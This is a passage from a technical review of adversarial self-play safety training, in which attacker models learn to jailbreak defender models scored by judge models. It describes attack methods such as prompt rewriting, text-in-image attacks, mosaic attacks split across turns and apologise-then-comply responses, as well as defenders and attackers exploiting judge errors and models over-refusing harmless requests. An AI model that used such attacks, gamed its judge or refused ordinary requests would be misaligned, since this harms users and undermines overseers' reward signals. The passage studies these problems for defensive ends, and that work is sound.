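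The filter has no upper limit, so it also keeps attacks that succeed every time. The filter that Bao and colleagues use for edited pictures would drop these. The defender can't learn from these attacks until it sometimes refuses them, which may happen for some of them later in the round, once training on other attacks has made refusals more common.

For every attack that passes the filter, Dai and colleagues add one harmless pair drawn at random from the round's data. The defender then trains on this half-and-half mixture. A program checks each response against a list of common refusal phrases and compares the result with the label for that pair:

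$$R_{\text{def}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response refuses and the label is "refuse"}\\ 1 & \text{if it does not refuse and the label is "answer"}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every filtered attack has the label "refuse" and every pair from the harmless pool has the label "answer". The attacker's output therefore takes little work to use, because nobody has to write a model answer for each new attack. However, any mistakes Llama Guard makes carry over into the labels. If it wrongly judges the answers to a harmless question unsafe, the defender will learn to refuse that question.

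### Two rules for one game

The attacker and defender earn rewards under different rules. One reward depends on whether Llama Guard finds the answer unsafe, and the other on whether the answer contains a refusal phrase. If the attack uses the correct layout and Llama Guard judges correctly, the rewards are as follows.

| Defender's response to the attack | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
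| Refuses | 0 | 1 |
| Gives harmful help | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a safe answer without a refusal phrase | 0 | 0 |
| Apologises, then gives harmful help | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, an attack gets the defender to apologize and then give harmful help. The attack passes the filter because Llama Guard counts it as a success, but the defender still receives the full reward for its response, so the loop can't correct this failure by itself. In the third row, the defender receives no reward for a safe partial answer, even though that may be the best answer available.

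These two ways of scoring disagree in practice. In *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) scored vision-language models' responses to jailbreaks with both refusal-phrase matching and Llama Guard, and found that the two agreed about as often as chance. They also told models to say sorry after answering. For InternVL2, which follows instructions well, this alone produced favourable results. No one has reported SecTOW's defender learning to do this. GRPO could reinforce the behaviour only if the defender sometimes produced it by accident.

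### Deciding when to stop

As the rounds go on, the attacker may become repetitive and the defender may refuse more and more harmless requests. Dai and colleagues measure both problems on validation data held back from training, and stop when either measure crosses a limit.

For the attacker they compute a diversity score. If it has written *N* questions *q*, the score is

$$D = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\bigl[1-\operatorname{sim}(q_i,q_j)\bigr]$$

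where sim is the similarity of two questions. The score is thus the average difference between all pairs of questions. Training stops when it has fallen by 10% from its initial value. If the average similarity was 0.40 at first, for instance, the score was 0.60, and training would stop at 0.54. The similarity comes from a string-matching program that compares spelling. Fifty versions of one pretext in different words could therefore count as diverse.

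For the defender, the limit is an over-refusal rate of 5% on harmless pairs.

### What three rounds achieved

Dai and colleagues tested the defender on four collections of image–text jailbreaks. They also measured accuracy and over-refusal on MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions with pictures. The comparison models received only supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, either in full or with early stopping. The early-stopped model also served as the defender's cold start. All figures are percentages.

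| Test | Original model | Full fine-tuning | Early-stopped (cold start) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV-28k, attack success | 19.18 | 0.62 | 11.99 | 2.61 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| FigStep, attack success | 33.20 | 0.20 | 15.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| SafeBench, attack success | 14.04 | 0.48 | 4.43 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| MM-SafetyBench, attack success | 67.26 | 13.99 | 42.82 | 5.22 | 4.25 | 2.98 |
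| MMMU, over-refusal | 0.00 | 20.56 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| MMMU, accuracy | 54.11 | 52.67 | 54.00 | 54.44 | 54.00 | 54.22 |

Full fine-tuning on a fixed dataset does about as well as SecTOW on three of the four jailbreak tests. The gap is 0.01 percentage points on JailBreakV-28k and one prompt out of 500 on FigStep. SecTOW is clearly safer only on MM-SafetyBench, at 3.0% against 14.0% for full fine-tuning.

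Much of SecTOW's advantage therefore comes from avoiding needless refusals. Full fine-tuning made the model refuse a fifth of the exam questions, while SecTOW's defender refused fewer than one in a hundred. When fine-tuning was stopped early enough to avoid this, attacks from JailBreakV-28k succeeded 12% of the time. SecTOW kept both needless refusals and successful attacks low, which neither version of fine-tuning did.

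The over-refusal figure for full fine-tuning seems high given how little accuracy fell, though. The percentages are consistent with a 900-question test on which the model refused 185 questions but got only about 13 fewer right than the original model. Perhaps it mostly refused questions it would have got wrong anyway. Or it may have apologised and then answered, in which case a phrase detector would count more refusals than a user would notice.

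One likely reason for the over-refusal is that fine-tuning on VLGuard teaches a model to link refusal with superficial features of a question's wording. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found this in LLaVA-1.5, another vision-language model, which answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones as a result. The paper did not test SecTOW, but SecTOW's cold start uses the same dataset. SecTOW's later training adds thousands of harmless questions with other wording, which might weaken the link.

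Exam questions are also an easy test of over-refusal, because hardly any of them resemble a harmful request. Guo and colleagues used a harder test and found that models trained on VLGuard often refused even to describe a harmless picture. VLGuard's harmless pairs, which most resemble its harmful ones, make up only about 6% of SecTOW's harmless pool. So the defender trains on few of the borderline cases where needless refusals are most likely, and the MMMU result doesn't measure how well it handles them.

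### How much the rounds and the attacker contributed

Most of the improvement comes in the first round. On MM-SafetyBench, attack success falls by 37.6 percentage points between the cold start and the end of round 1, then by 2.2 more over the next two rounds. Those later rounds still remove about 43% of the attacks that succeed after round 1 on MM-SafetyBench, and about three quarters of those on JailBreakV-28k. But each round also adds new data and training steps, so some of that gain might have come without any change in the attacker.

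Dai and colleagues compare reinforcement learning on the attacker's questions with supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard, so both the training method and the data differ. The comparisons lack a control that separates the two. GRPO could be run without an attacker on VLGuard's original pairs and the harmless pool, because the defender's reward needs only a "refuse" or "answer" label, which those pairs already have. That run would show how much the attacker contributed. A run with a frozen attacker that supplied fresh questions in every round would show how much the attacker's training contributed.

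The results for FigStep can't depend much on the attacker either. FigStep attacks through text in the image, which SecTOW's attacker can't add. According to Guo and colleagues, VLGuard includes images with text, and full fine-tuning on it already cut FigStep's success rate to 0.2%.

Simple defences often score well on these benchmarks, so a near-zero attack success rate is weaker evidence of a good defence than it appears. In published results that Guo and colleagues collected, fine-tuning on VLGuard cut FigStep's success rate against LLaVA-1.5-7B from 90.4% to zero, and AdaShield, which only adds a defensive prompt, cut MM-SafetyBench's success rate against CogVLM from 83.6% to 1.4%.

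Among the other defences compared on Qwen2-VL-7B, MIRage comes closest to SecTOW. It trains on a fixed dataset of safety examples with several images each. It reduces the attack success rate to 3.2% on MM-SafetyBench, almost level with SecTOW's 2.98%, and to about 1% on FigStep. SecTOW leads more clearly on a small version of JailBreakV-28k, where 0.7% of attacks succeed, compared with 6.1% for MIRage. The competitors' numbers are the best results from their own papers, and differences in scoring may explain some of the gaps.

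### Taking out one part at a time

Dai and colleagues also ran SecTOW with individual parts removed. The table gives attack success on two benchmarks and the over-refusal rate and accuracy on MMMU, all in percent.

| Version | JailBreakV-28k | MM-SafetyBench | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SecTOW | 0.61 | 2.98 | 0.78 | 54.22 |
| One round only | 2.61 | 5.22 | 0.33 | 54.44 |
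| No limit on over-refusal | 0.61 | 3.23 | 13.33 | 52.89 |
| No limit on loss of diversity | 9.13 | 37.40 | 10.33 | 52.11 |
| No cold start | 9.29 | 41.98 | 0.11 | 53.89 |

The version without iteration has exactly the same scores as the defender after round 1, so comparing it with the defender after round 3 measures what rounds 2 and 3 added. The comparison does not measure the effect of training without an attacker.

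Removing the limit on over-refusal lets training continue past the stopping point. The extra training leaves safety almost unchanged, at least on these benchmarks, but the defender now refuses 13% of the exam questions.

The attacker's limit matters far more. Without it, the attacker collected high rewards during training while its questions became repetitive, and the defender learned little from them. After training, MM-SafetyBench attacks still succeeded 37% of the time, down only from 43% at the cold start, and over-refusal rose to 10%. The defender had probably learned to recognise superficial features of the attacker's repetitive questions, since it refused more harmless questions and still failed on many harmful ones.

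Leaving out the cold start does similar damage. When Dai and colleagues skipped it but kept the total number of training steps the same, attack success on MM-SafetyBench ended at 42%. Three rounds of reinforcement learning without a cold start achieved about as much as the short fine-tuning run that normally comes before them achieves alone. They attribute this to rewards being too sparse at the start for either model to learn. The experiment doesn't separate the attacker's cold start from the defender's, so it doesn't show whether one of them would be enough.

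### Whether the attacker kept up

The attacker became much better at its task. After each round, Dai and colleagues had it rewrite the requests in JailBreakV-28k and tested the rewritten requests on Qwen2-VL-7B. These succeeded 34% of the time after round 1, 40% after round 2 and 55% after round 3, compared with 19% for the original requests.

However, this test used the untrained base model as the target. An attacker could improve against that model every round and still fall behind the defender it is supposed to challenge. Its success rate against the current defender would show whether it kept up. Ge and colleagues reported that rate in every round for their text-only models, but SecTOW's main text does not. Two of SecTOW's worked examples show an attack that beats one round's defender and fails against the next round's, but two examples are too few to establish a trend.

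The main text also reports no adaptive attack on the finished defender. A direct test would freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it, preferably one that can edit the picture as well as the question. The attacks in all four safety benchmarks predate SecTOW's defender, so nobody designed them to exploit the weaknesses its training left.

### Searching for attacks instead of training an attacker

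The loop also works without reinforcement learning. *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CEMMA, which finds attacks through evolutionary search and updates the defender through supervised fine-tuning. A large language model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites the prompts, but its weights never change, so any improvement in the attacks comes from changes to the current collection of prompts.

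The search starts with 20 attacks from published benchmarks. Each has a picture, a question and a label for its harmful aim, and only the question can change. The defender answers, and a judge model rates the answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full harmful help, or −1 if it is off topic. The judge receives the answer and the harmful aim but not the question or the picture. Repeated rewriting can move the question away from its original aim, so an off-topic answer never counts as a success.

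The best successful attacks become the starting point for the next generation. Qwen3-Max writes new prompts by rewording a successful one, combining features of two prompts, or revising a third prompt based on how a success differs from a failure. If nothing succeeds, the search restarts from the original attacks.

Shi and colleagues first tested the search against a fixed model, Qwen-VL-Plus, using 60 prompts and five generations. The starting attacks succeeded about 39% of the time on each of two benchmarks. At the best point of each run, the success rate was between 57% and 79%, depending on the benchmark and on which language model did the rewriting. These peak rates slightly overstate the search's performance. Rewording alone soon stopped helping, and the weaker kinds of attack improved substantially only when the search could draw on the stronger ones.

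### An archive of past attacks

In the full CEMMA loop, every successful attack is kept permanently in an archive. After each generation, the defender is trained with LoRA on archived attacks and harmless conversations from VLGuard. The training target for each attack is a refusal in place of the original unsafe answer. Shi and colleagues report a mixture of 5% archived attacks and 90% harmless conversations, but don't explain the remaining 5%.

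In each round, SecTOW trains the defender only on new attacks, so the defender could in principle forget how to resist older ones, and an attacker could return to them. The defender's benchmark scores improved in every round, which gives no sign of forgetting, but there were only three rounds. The archive guards against forgetting by keeping old attacks in the training data, though a growing share of training then goes to attacks the defender already resists.

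Supervised fine-tuning also removes the need for a cold start because it supplies the refusal, so the defender can learn from an attack it has never resisted. The drawback, which Chen and colleagues identified, is that the defender may learn to associate refusal with particular phrasing in the question.

CEMMA hardly tests the archive's long-term value. The loop runs for three generations with 20 prompts each, so the archive can hold at most 60 attacks. Up to 20 of those are original benchmark attacks that worked without rewriting.

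### CEMMA and static fine-tuning compared

Shi and colleagues trained two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Shi and colleagues started the search from the attack types in the first three rows and classed the last three as "out of distribution".

| Test attacks | Qwen3-VL-8B: original | Static | CEMMA | LLaVA-1.5-7B: original | Static | CEMMA |
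|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| QR | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.9 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| FigStep | 30.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WR | 62.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| QR, from another benchmark | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 |
| VLGuard | 17.9 | 13.2 | 5.1 | 66.7 | 39.5 | 34.2 |

CEMMA matches or beats static fine-tuning in every row, but static fine-tuning already reduces attack success to zero in most rows. On Qwen3-VL-8B the two differ only on QR attacks from another benchmark and on VLGuard. On LLaVA-1.5-7B the biggest gap is on QR attacks of the kind used in training, where CEMMA reduces attack success to 10% and static fine-tuning only to 50%.

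The test sets seem to be tiny. Shi and colleagues don't state their sizes, but the percentages for VLGuard fit 38 or 39 prompts, and some of the others fit only about ten. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the difference between 39.5% and 34.2% would then be 15 successes against 13. The reported totals for all out-of-distribution attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B, 7.7% and 2.5%, fit 6 successes in 78 and 2 in 79, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

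One result in the table supports this reading. After static fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B was much weaker against QR attacks of the kind it had trained on than against QR attacks from another benchmark (50% versus 6.2%). One would expect the opposite, but a handful of prompts is enough to produce such a reversal.

The over-refusal results are encouraging but come from an equally small sample. On Qwen3-VL-8B, neither CEMMA nor static fine-tuning led to any refusals of harmless conversations. Adding AdaShield's defensive prompt reduced out-of-distribution attack success to 1.25% for both, but raised over-refusal to 40% after static fine-tuning and only 7.5% after CEMMA. These percentages suggest a sample of about 40 conversations, with 16 refusals against 3, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the conversations come from VLGuard, which also supplied the harmless training data, so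 they are probably easier for a defender than unfamiliar requests.

Most of the out-of-distribution attacks also closely resemble the training attacks. WR and Mirror are two variants of one published method. The QR attacks in the fifth row use the same technique as the QR attacks in training but carry different requests. A score of zero on these attacks shows that the defender's training carries over to new requests and to a closely related technique, which is useful but far from general robustness.

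Both defenders do worst on VLGuard's harmful questions, the only test in the table that doesn't share a technique with the training attacks. About 5% of these questions still succeed against Qwen3-VL-8B after CEMMA. Against LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34.2% still succeed after three generations of search, although attack success fell to zero on the tests that share a technique with the training attacks.

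## Setting rewards so that refusing everything does not win

A defender can stop every jailbreak by refusing every prompt, so its rewards have to make that a losing strategy. All the attacker–defender games in this section use only text, even when the model can also read images.

Liu and colleagues tested an existing defence, LLM-LAT, on Llama-3.1-8B. It brought harmful answers close to zero, but the share of harmless test prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

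### How many harmless prompts are enough

SecTOW pairs every attack with a harmless question, and a short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the defender earns 1 point for refusing an attack or answering a harmless prompt, and 0 otherwise. Let *b* be the share of harmless prompts. A defender that refuses everything earns 1 − *b* on average. A defender with an attack success rate of 3% and an over-refusal rate of 1% earns

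$$0.97(1-b) + 0.99b$$

If every prompt is an attack, refusing everything earns 1 point and the more useful defender earns 0.97. The useful defender earns more once the share of benign prompts, *b*, exceeds about 2.9%.

A weaker defender needs a larger share of harmless prompts to score better than refusing everything would. If *a* is the attack success rate and *o* is the over-refusal rate, that share must exceed *a*/(*a* + 1 − *o*). At its cold start, SecTOW's defender failed on 43% of the attacks in MM-SafetyBench and refused almost no harmless questions, so the threshold was about 30%. When half the prompts are harmless, refusing everything scores worse than any defender whose over-refusal and attack success rates add up to less than 100%.

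The threshold also depends on the weights. If the reward penalizes a harmful answer ten times as heavily as a needless refusal, the threshold for the 3% defender rises from 2.9% to about 23%.

If the harmless prompts look nothing like the attacks, the defender can score well by refusing anything that looks suspicious, even when a large share of the prompts are harmless. Liu and colleagues therefore have their attacker disguise both harmless and harmful prompts.

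### A safety guarantee at equilibrium

The Self-RedTeam system comes with a theorem about a game in which the attacker sends a prompt, the defender responds, and a judge gives the defender a reward between −1 and 1. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe response and 0 or more for a safe one. The attacker gets the defender's reward with the sign reversed.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, this happens when both players choose at random, with equal odds for each move. By the theorem, if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the judge scores the defender's response to every prompt as safe.

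The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some prompt draws an unsafe response from the equilibrium defender. An attacker that always sent this prompt would give the defender a reward of −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward is −1. But the defender could do better by refusing everything, which earns 0, so the two models are not at equilibrium.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

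- The game is zero-sum, which means that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.
- The judge's verdicts define what is safe. If the judge misses a kind of harm, the guarantee doesn't cover it.
- A plain refusal earns 0 on every prompt.
- The attacker can send any prompt. If an attacker for a vision-language model can't change the picture, the guarantee doesn't extend to altered pictures.
- Both players have reached the equilibrium, which real training may never do.

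The rewards used in training are more detailed than those in the theorem. One part depends on whether the response is harmful, and another on whether the defender was right to refuse or answer. For illustration, if these parts are worth 2 points and 1 point, the defender's rewards are as follows.

| Prompt | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +3 | +1 | −3 |
| Harmless | +1 | +3 | −1 |

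With these weights, every safe response earns a positive reward and every harmful one a negative reward, so the proof still holds. If the refusal part were larger, a needless refusal would earn a negative reward, and the defender would no longer have a safe fallback for every prompt. As in SecTOW, a safe partial answer to a harmful prompt earns less than a flat refusal.

### What Self-RedTeam achieved

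Liu and colleagues trained five models on 26,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Half of the prompts were harmless. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the rest went to the defender unchanged. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, labeled the prompts and responses. The attacker earned extra reward when its rewrite kept a harmful prompt harmful or a harmless one harmless.

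The same model played both attacker and defender, and reasoned privately before each move. To keep it good at ordinary conversation, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 30,000 answers it had written before the training. The table gives results for two of the models, in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-14B: before | After | Llama-3.1-8B: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, attack success | 16.9 | 8.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
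| WildJailbreak, attack success | 74.2 | 37.2 | 67.5 | 21.4 |
| DAN, attack success | 21.7 | 10.6 | 54.0 | 23.9 |
| HarmBench, attack success | 13.1 | 6.4 | 25.9 | 14.4 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 99.2 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 95.6 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 94.9 |

Attack success fell by half or more in nearly every case, and the models still answered most harmless prompts. But these defenders are far from the theorem's equilibrium. More than a third of WildJailbreak's attacks still worked on the larger model, even though that model's training prompts came from the same collection. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, succeeded 76% of the time before training and 66% after.

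A Qwen2.5-14B defender trained on fixed prompts, with the same extra fine-tuning as the self-play defender, failed on 50.5% of WildJailbreak's attacks and answered 98.8% of the benchmark's harmless prompts. On an equal mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, it would give the right response 74% of the time, compared with 80% for the self-play defender. The self-play defender therefore gained more in safety than it lost in helpfulness.

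The rewards didn't always prevent over-refusal. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, even though the rewards still favoured answering them. The model may have needed the reasoning to tell disguised harmless prompts from real attacks.

### Refusing everything can also be an equilibrium

The proof uses the always-refusing defender as a fallback, but the theorem does not rule out an equilibrium in which the defender always refuses. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an equilibrium can exist.

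Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which no response earns more than a refusal. A defender that refuses everything earns 0. It can't raise that reward and the attacker can't lower it, so neither player gains by changing. An ideal defender, which refuses malicious prompts and answers all others helpfully, also earns 0 against this attacker. The two defenders behave very differently on harmless prompts, but they get the same reward here, so the reward can't steer training towards the better one.

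This corresponds to *b* = 0 in the earlier calculation. Self-RedTeam's training avoids this case by supplying harmless prompts and rewarding the attacker for keeping them harmless. The objection means that the theorem doesn't establish that the defender is useful, but the implemented rewards favour a useful defender over one that refuses everything.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, extend the objection to multi-turn conversations. They study mosaic attacks, in which an adversary splits a harmful request into pieces that each look harmless. Their Proposition 6.1 concerns a game that scores only malicious conversations. If refusing at every turn is always safe, a defender that does so gets the highest possible payoff, 0, against every attacker. Always refusing therefore forms an equilibrium with any attacker strategy.

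One proposed objective is to choose, among defenders that never fail, the one that is most helpful in the worst case. Unlike a sum of rewards, this doesn't let the defender make up for a harmful answer by being helpful elsewhere. If a safe and helpful defender exists, the objective also rules out refusing everything. But nobody can confirm that a large language model never fails, so the objective is hard to train on.

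Rewards also can't make up for information that the defender lacks. The same message may be an innocent question in one conversation and the last piece of an attack in another. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a defender that sees only the current message can't be both perfectly safe and helpful in such a case. The same is true if it sees only a fixed number of recent messages, because the messages that reveal the attack may have come earlier.

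In experiments, self-play made defenders safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. On WildJailbreak, attack success against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For Gemma-4-26B-A4B, attack success fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

If a harmful answer and a needless refusal count equally, the trained Gemma defender scores higher than the original only when harmless prompts make up less than 36% of the total. For Qwen, the limit is about 60%. Many deployed models receive mostly harmless requests, so whether this training was worthwhile depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal.

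### One model in both roles

*The Attacker in the Mirror* also criticises Self-RedTeam for using one set of weights for both roles. If *r* is the defender's reward, each game changes the weights in roughly the direction

$$r\,\bigl[\nabla \log p(\text{response}) - \nabla \log p(\text{attack})\bigr]$$

Here ∇ log *p* is the direction that makes a text more likely. When the defender resists, *r* is positive, so the update makes the response more likely and the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, *r* is negative and both effects reverse.

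Two separate models would each take their own part of this update, but in a shared model both parts change the same weights, so improving the defender may weaken the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model drifts towards self-consistency and puts too little pressure on its own defences. The formula shows that the roles can interfere, but not by how much. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the advantages separately for each role, which suggests that the opposing signals cause difficulties.

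The proposed remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), freezes the original model and trains two LoRA adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. Training the attacker therefore does not change the defender's weights, and the adapters increase the parameter count by only about 1 to 3%. ABS keeps Self-RedTeam's instructions and uses the same judge. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

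| Model | Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 28.2 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 23.4 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 |
| | ABS | 12.2 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 27.9 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 17.8 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 |
| | ABS | 16.9 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 14.6 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 |
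| | Self-RedTeam | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| | ABS | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 |

ABS is clearly better for the smallest model, about equal for the middle one, and worse on three of the four tests for the largest. A larger model may have enough capacity to keep the roles separate within one set of weights. The effect on over-refusal is small, and its direction is uncertain. La Malfa and colleagues give two figures for the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the 7-billion-parameter ABS model answers, 88.4% and 91.5%, while the original model answers 91.2%.

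The attackers improved more consistently. On 100 harmful requests, the ABS attacker succeeded against the original 3-billion-parameter model 35% of the time, compared with 18% for Self-RedTeam's attacker. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 24% and 9%. GPT-5.4 judged these attacks. According to its analysis, part of the gap for the 3-billion-parameter model arose because Self-RedTeam's attacker often wrote advice on improving a prompt instead of a prompt.

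ABS separates the roles and also freezes the original weights. Testing a single adapter shared by both roles would show which of these changes matters. LoRA training also collapsed in some runs, and the model produced only exclamation marks.

### Rewarding the attacker for the right failures

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains from anything that lowers the defender's reward. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this includes making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good safe reply. The attacker can then win without finding a real jailbreak.

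AdvGame trains the attacker and defender as separate models with different goals. For a harmless prompt, the defender is rewarded for helping, and the attacker is rewarded for getting the defender to deflect the request. For a harmful prompt, the defender should deflect, and the attacker tries to get it to help. Writing gibberish doesn't help the attacker with either goal. Deflecting means offering safe information on a related subject, which is more useful than a flat refusal.

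The judge compares two outputs and picks the better one instead of scoring each, because language models are more reliable at such choices than at assigning a score. If only one of two attacks keeps the meaning of the original prompt, that attack wins automatically. Training then uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one.

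Comparing two answers to the same question cancels some of the judge's errors. If the judge is too strict about medical questions, for example, it will mark down both answers to a medical question, and the better one can still win. The comparison won't cancel a preference for a style, such as long answers or polite warnings, because the defender can adopt that style in one answer and not the other.

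Comparing pairs of responses may not fix a defender that already refuses everything. If both of its responses to a harmless question are refusals, the judge can only pick the better refusal, so training never rewards a useful answer. GRPO has the same problem when every response in a group earns the same reward. The training mixture therefore has to include harmless prompts from the start, while the defender still answers some of them.

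Paulus and colleagues report that AdvGame made Qwen2.5-7B more resistant to attacks while preserving or improving its usefulness.

### Separate models that take turns

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps the zero-sum core but trains separate attacker and defender models with GRPO, freezing one while the other learns. Before these rounds begin, the attacker trains on worked examples of 20 ways to rewrite a prompt.

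MAGIC also relies on an equilibrium stronger than a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the defender answers a prompt very helpfully 60% of the time, for a reward of +1, and harmfully 40% of the time, for a reward of −1, so its average reward is +0.2. If the attacker never sends this prompt because it does better with prompts that limit the defender's reward to 0, a Nash equilibrium can include this behaviour.

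In MAGIC, the attacker moves first and the defender responds. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires the defender's response to be the best available for every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A harmful answer earns less than a refusal, so it is never the best available, which rules out the 60–40 defender. The theorem's guarantee is stronger because it assumes more about the defender. In practice, the defender trains only on prompts that come up, so the guarantee doesn't explain how the defender would become safe on the others.

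Wen and colleagues changed or removed the attacker to test what it contributed. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the average score on an equal mixture of WildJailbreak's harmful and harmless prompts.

| Defender's training | XSTest, harmless prompts answered | WildJailbreak, attack success | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | Score |
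|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 70.1 | 99.2 | 64.6 |
| No attacker | 99.6 | 12.7 | 49.6 | 68.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 81.2 | 12.7 | 91.6 | 89.5 |
| Base model as attacker | 88.8 | 8.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Complete MAGIC | 94.5 | 19.8 | 96.8 | 88.5 |

The defender trained without an attacker learned the shortcut of refusing whatever looked suspicious. It answered almost all of XSTest's harmless prompts but refused half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts that are phrased like attacks. Refusal counts on XSTest alone would not have shown this.

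The complete version of MAGIC doesn't have the lowest attack success rate. More of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded against the defender trained with a learning attacker than against the one trained with a frozen attacker, but it also refused less, and the two defenders have almost the same score on that collection. The learning attacker has a clearer advantage on ordinary tasks. The defender trained with it answered 94.5% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 81.2% for the other defender, and kept its ability to follow instructions. This is evidence that a learning attacker can produce a more useful defender, but not that it produces a more robust one.

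The balance also varied with size. After MAGIC training, Qwen2.5-14B answered 88.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, down from 93.6%.

The attacker's reward also has a weakness, because it contains no term for keeping the meaning of the original prompt. The label "harmful" comes from the original prompt, not the rewritten one. If the attacker rewrites a harmful request into a harmless one and the defender answers it, the defender misses the reward for refusing and the attacker gains reward. The defender then learns to refuse harmless prompts. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both check for this.

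### Training the judge as well

The judge is fixed in all these systems, but *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker, the defender and the judge in turn. In each cycle, the judge learns from the latest attacks and responses, which several other models label by majority vote.

The defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a response that is both safe and helpful. Even when the prompt is harmful, it therefore earns more for a safe and helpful response than for a plain refusal. Self-RedTeam instead gives the plain refusal the higher reward when the prompt is harmful.

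After ten cycles, attack success against Qwen3-14B fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench. The model's scores on reasoning and coding tests barely changed, but those tests, like SecTOW's exam questions, provide little evidence about over-refusal.

The judges improved too. On a test with three possible labels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for the 4-billion-parameter judge, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the 8-billion-parameter judge, and from 97.0% to 98.2% for the 14-billion-parameter judge. The test included only responses on which two labelling methods agreed, which probably removed many of the difficult cases. Even so, the two smaller judges mislabelled more than a third of the responses after training, and their labels set the rewards for the other two players.

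Tan and colleagues warn that a closed loop may amplify the judge's errors. Retraining can correct the judge's mistakes when the voting models detect them, but the judge will also learn the mistakes that most of those models share.

### How both players learn the judge's mistakes

Reinforcement learning makes any response the judge rewards more likely, including those rewarded by mistake. In a zero-sum game, the four possible verdicts affect the players as follows.

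| Defender's answer | Judge's verdict | Attacker learns to | Defender learns to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Unsafe | Send more such prompts | Stop giving such answers |
| Harmful | Safe | Send fewer such prompts | Give more such answers |
| Harmless | Unsafe | Send more such prompts | Stop giving such answers |
| Harmless | Safe | Send fewer such prompts | Give more such answers |

In the second row, the judge misses a harmful answer. The defender learns to repeat it, and the attacker moves on to other prompts because it received no reward. Both reported success rates then look good even though a weakness remains. In the third row, the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer. The attacker looks for more prompts that cause this mistake, and the defender learns to refuse them.

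Rare mistakes by the judge can have a large effect on training. Suppose the judge mistakenly passes 2% of harmful answers, and the defender produces eight harmful answers to one attack. There is about a 15% chance that the judge passes at least one. If it passes exactly one, that answer gets the largest advantage GRPO can give in a group of eight. Training then makes that kind of answer more common, so the judge's error rate on the defender's answers can rise well above 2%.

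Liu and colleagues offer evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains don't come from exploiting WildGuard. Training with Qwen3Guard as the judge instead improved the defender's scores on WildGuard about as much. The defender also resisted PAIR, AutoDAN and X-Teaming better than the original model did, according to other judges. The gains are therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks, though several judges could still make the same mistakes.

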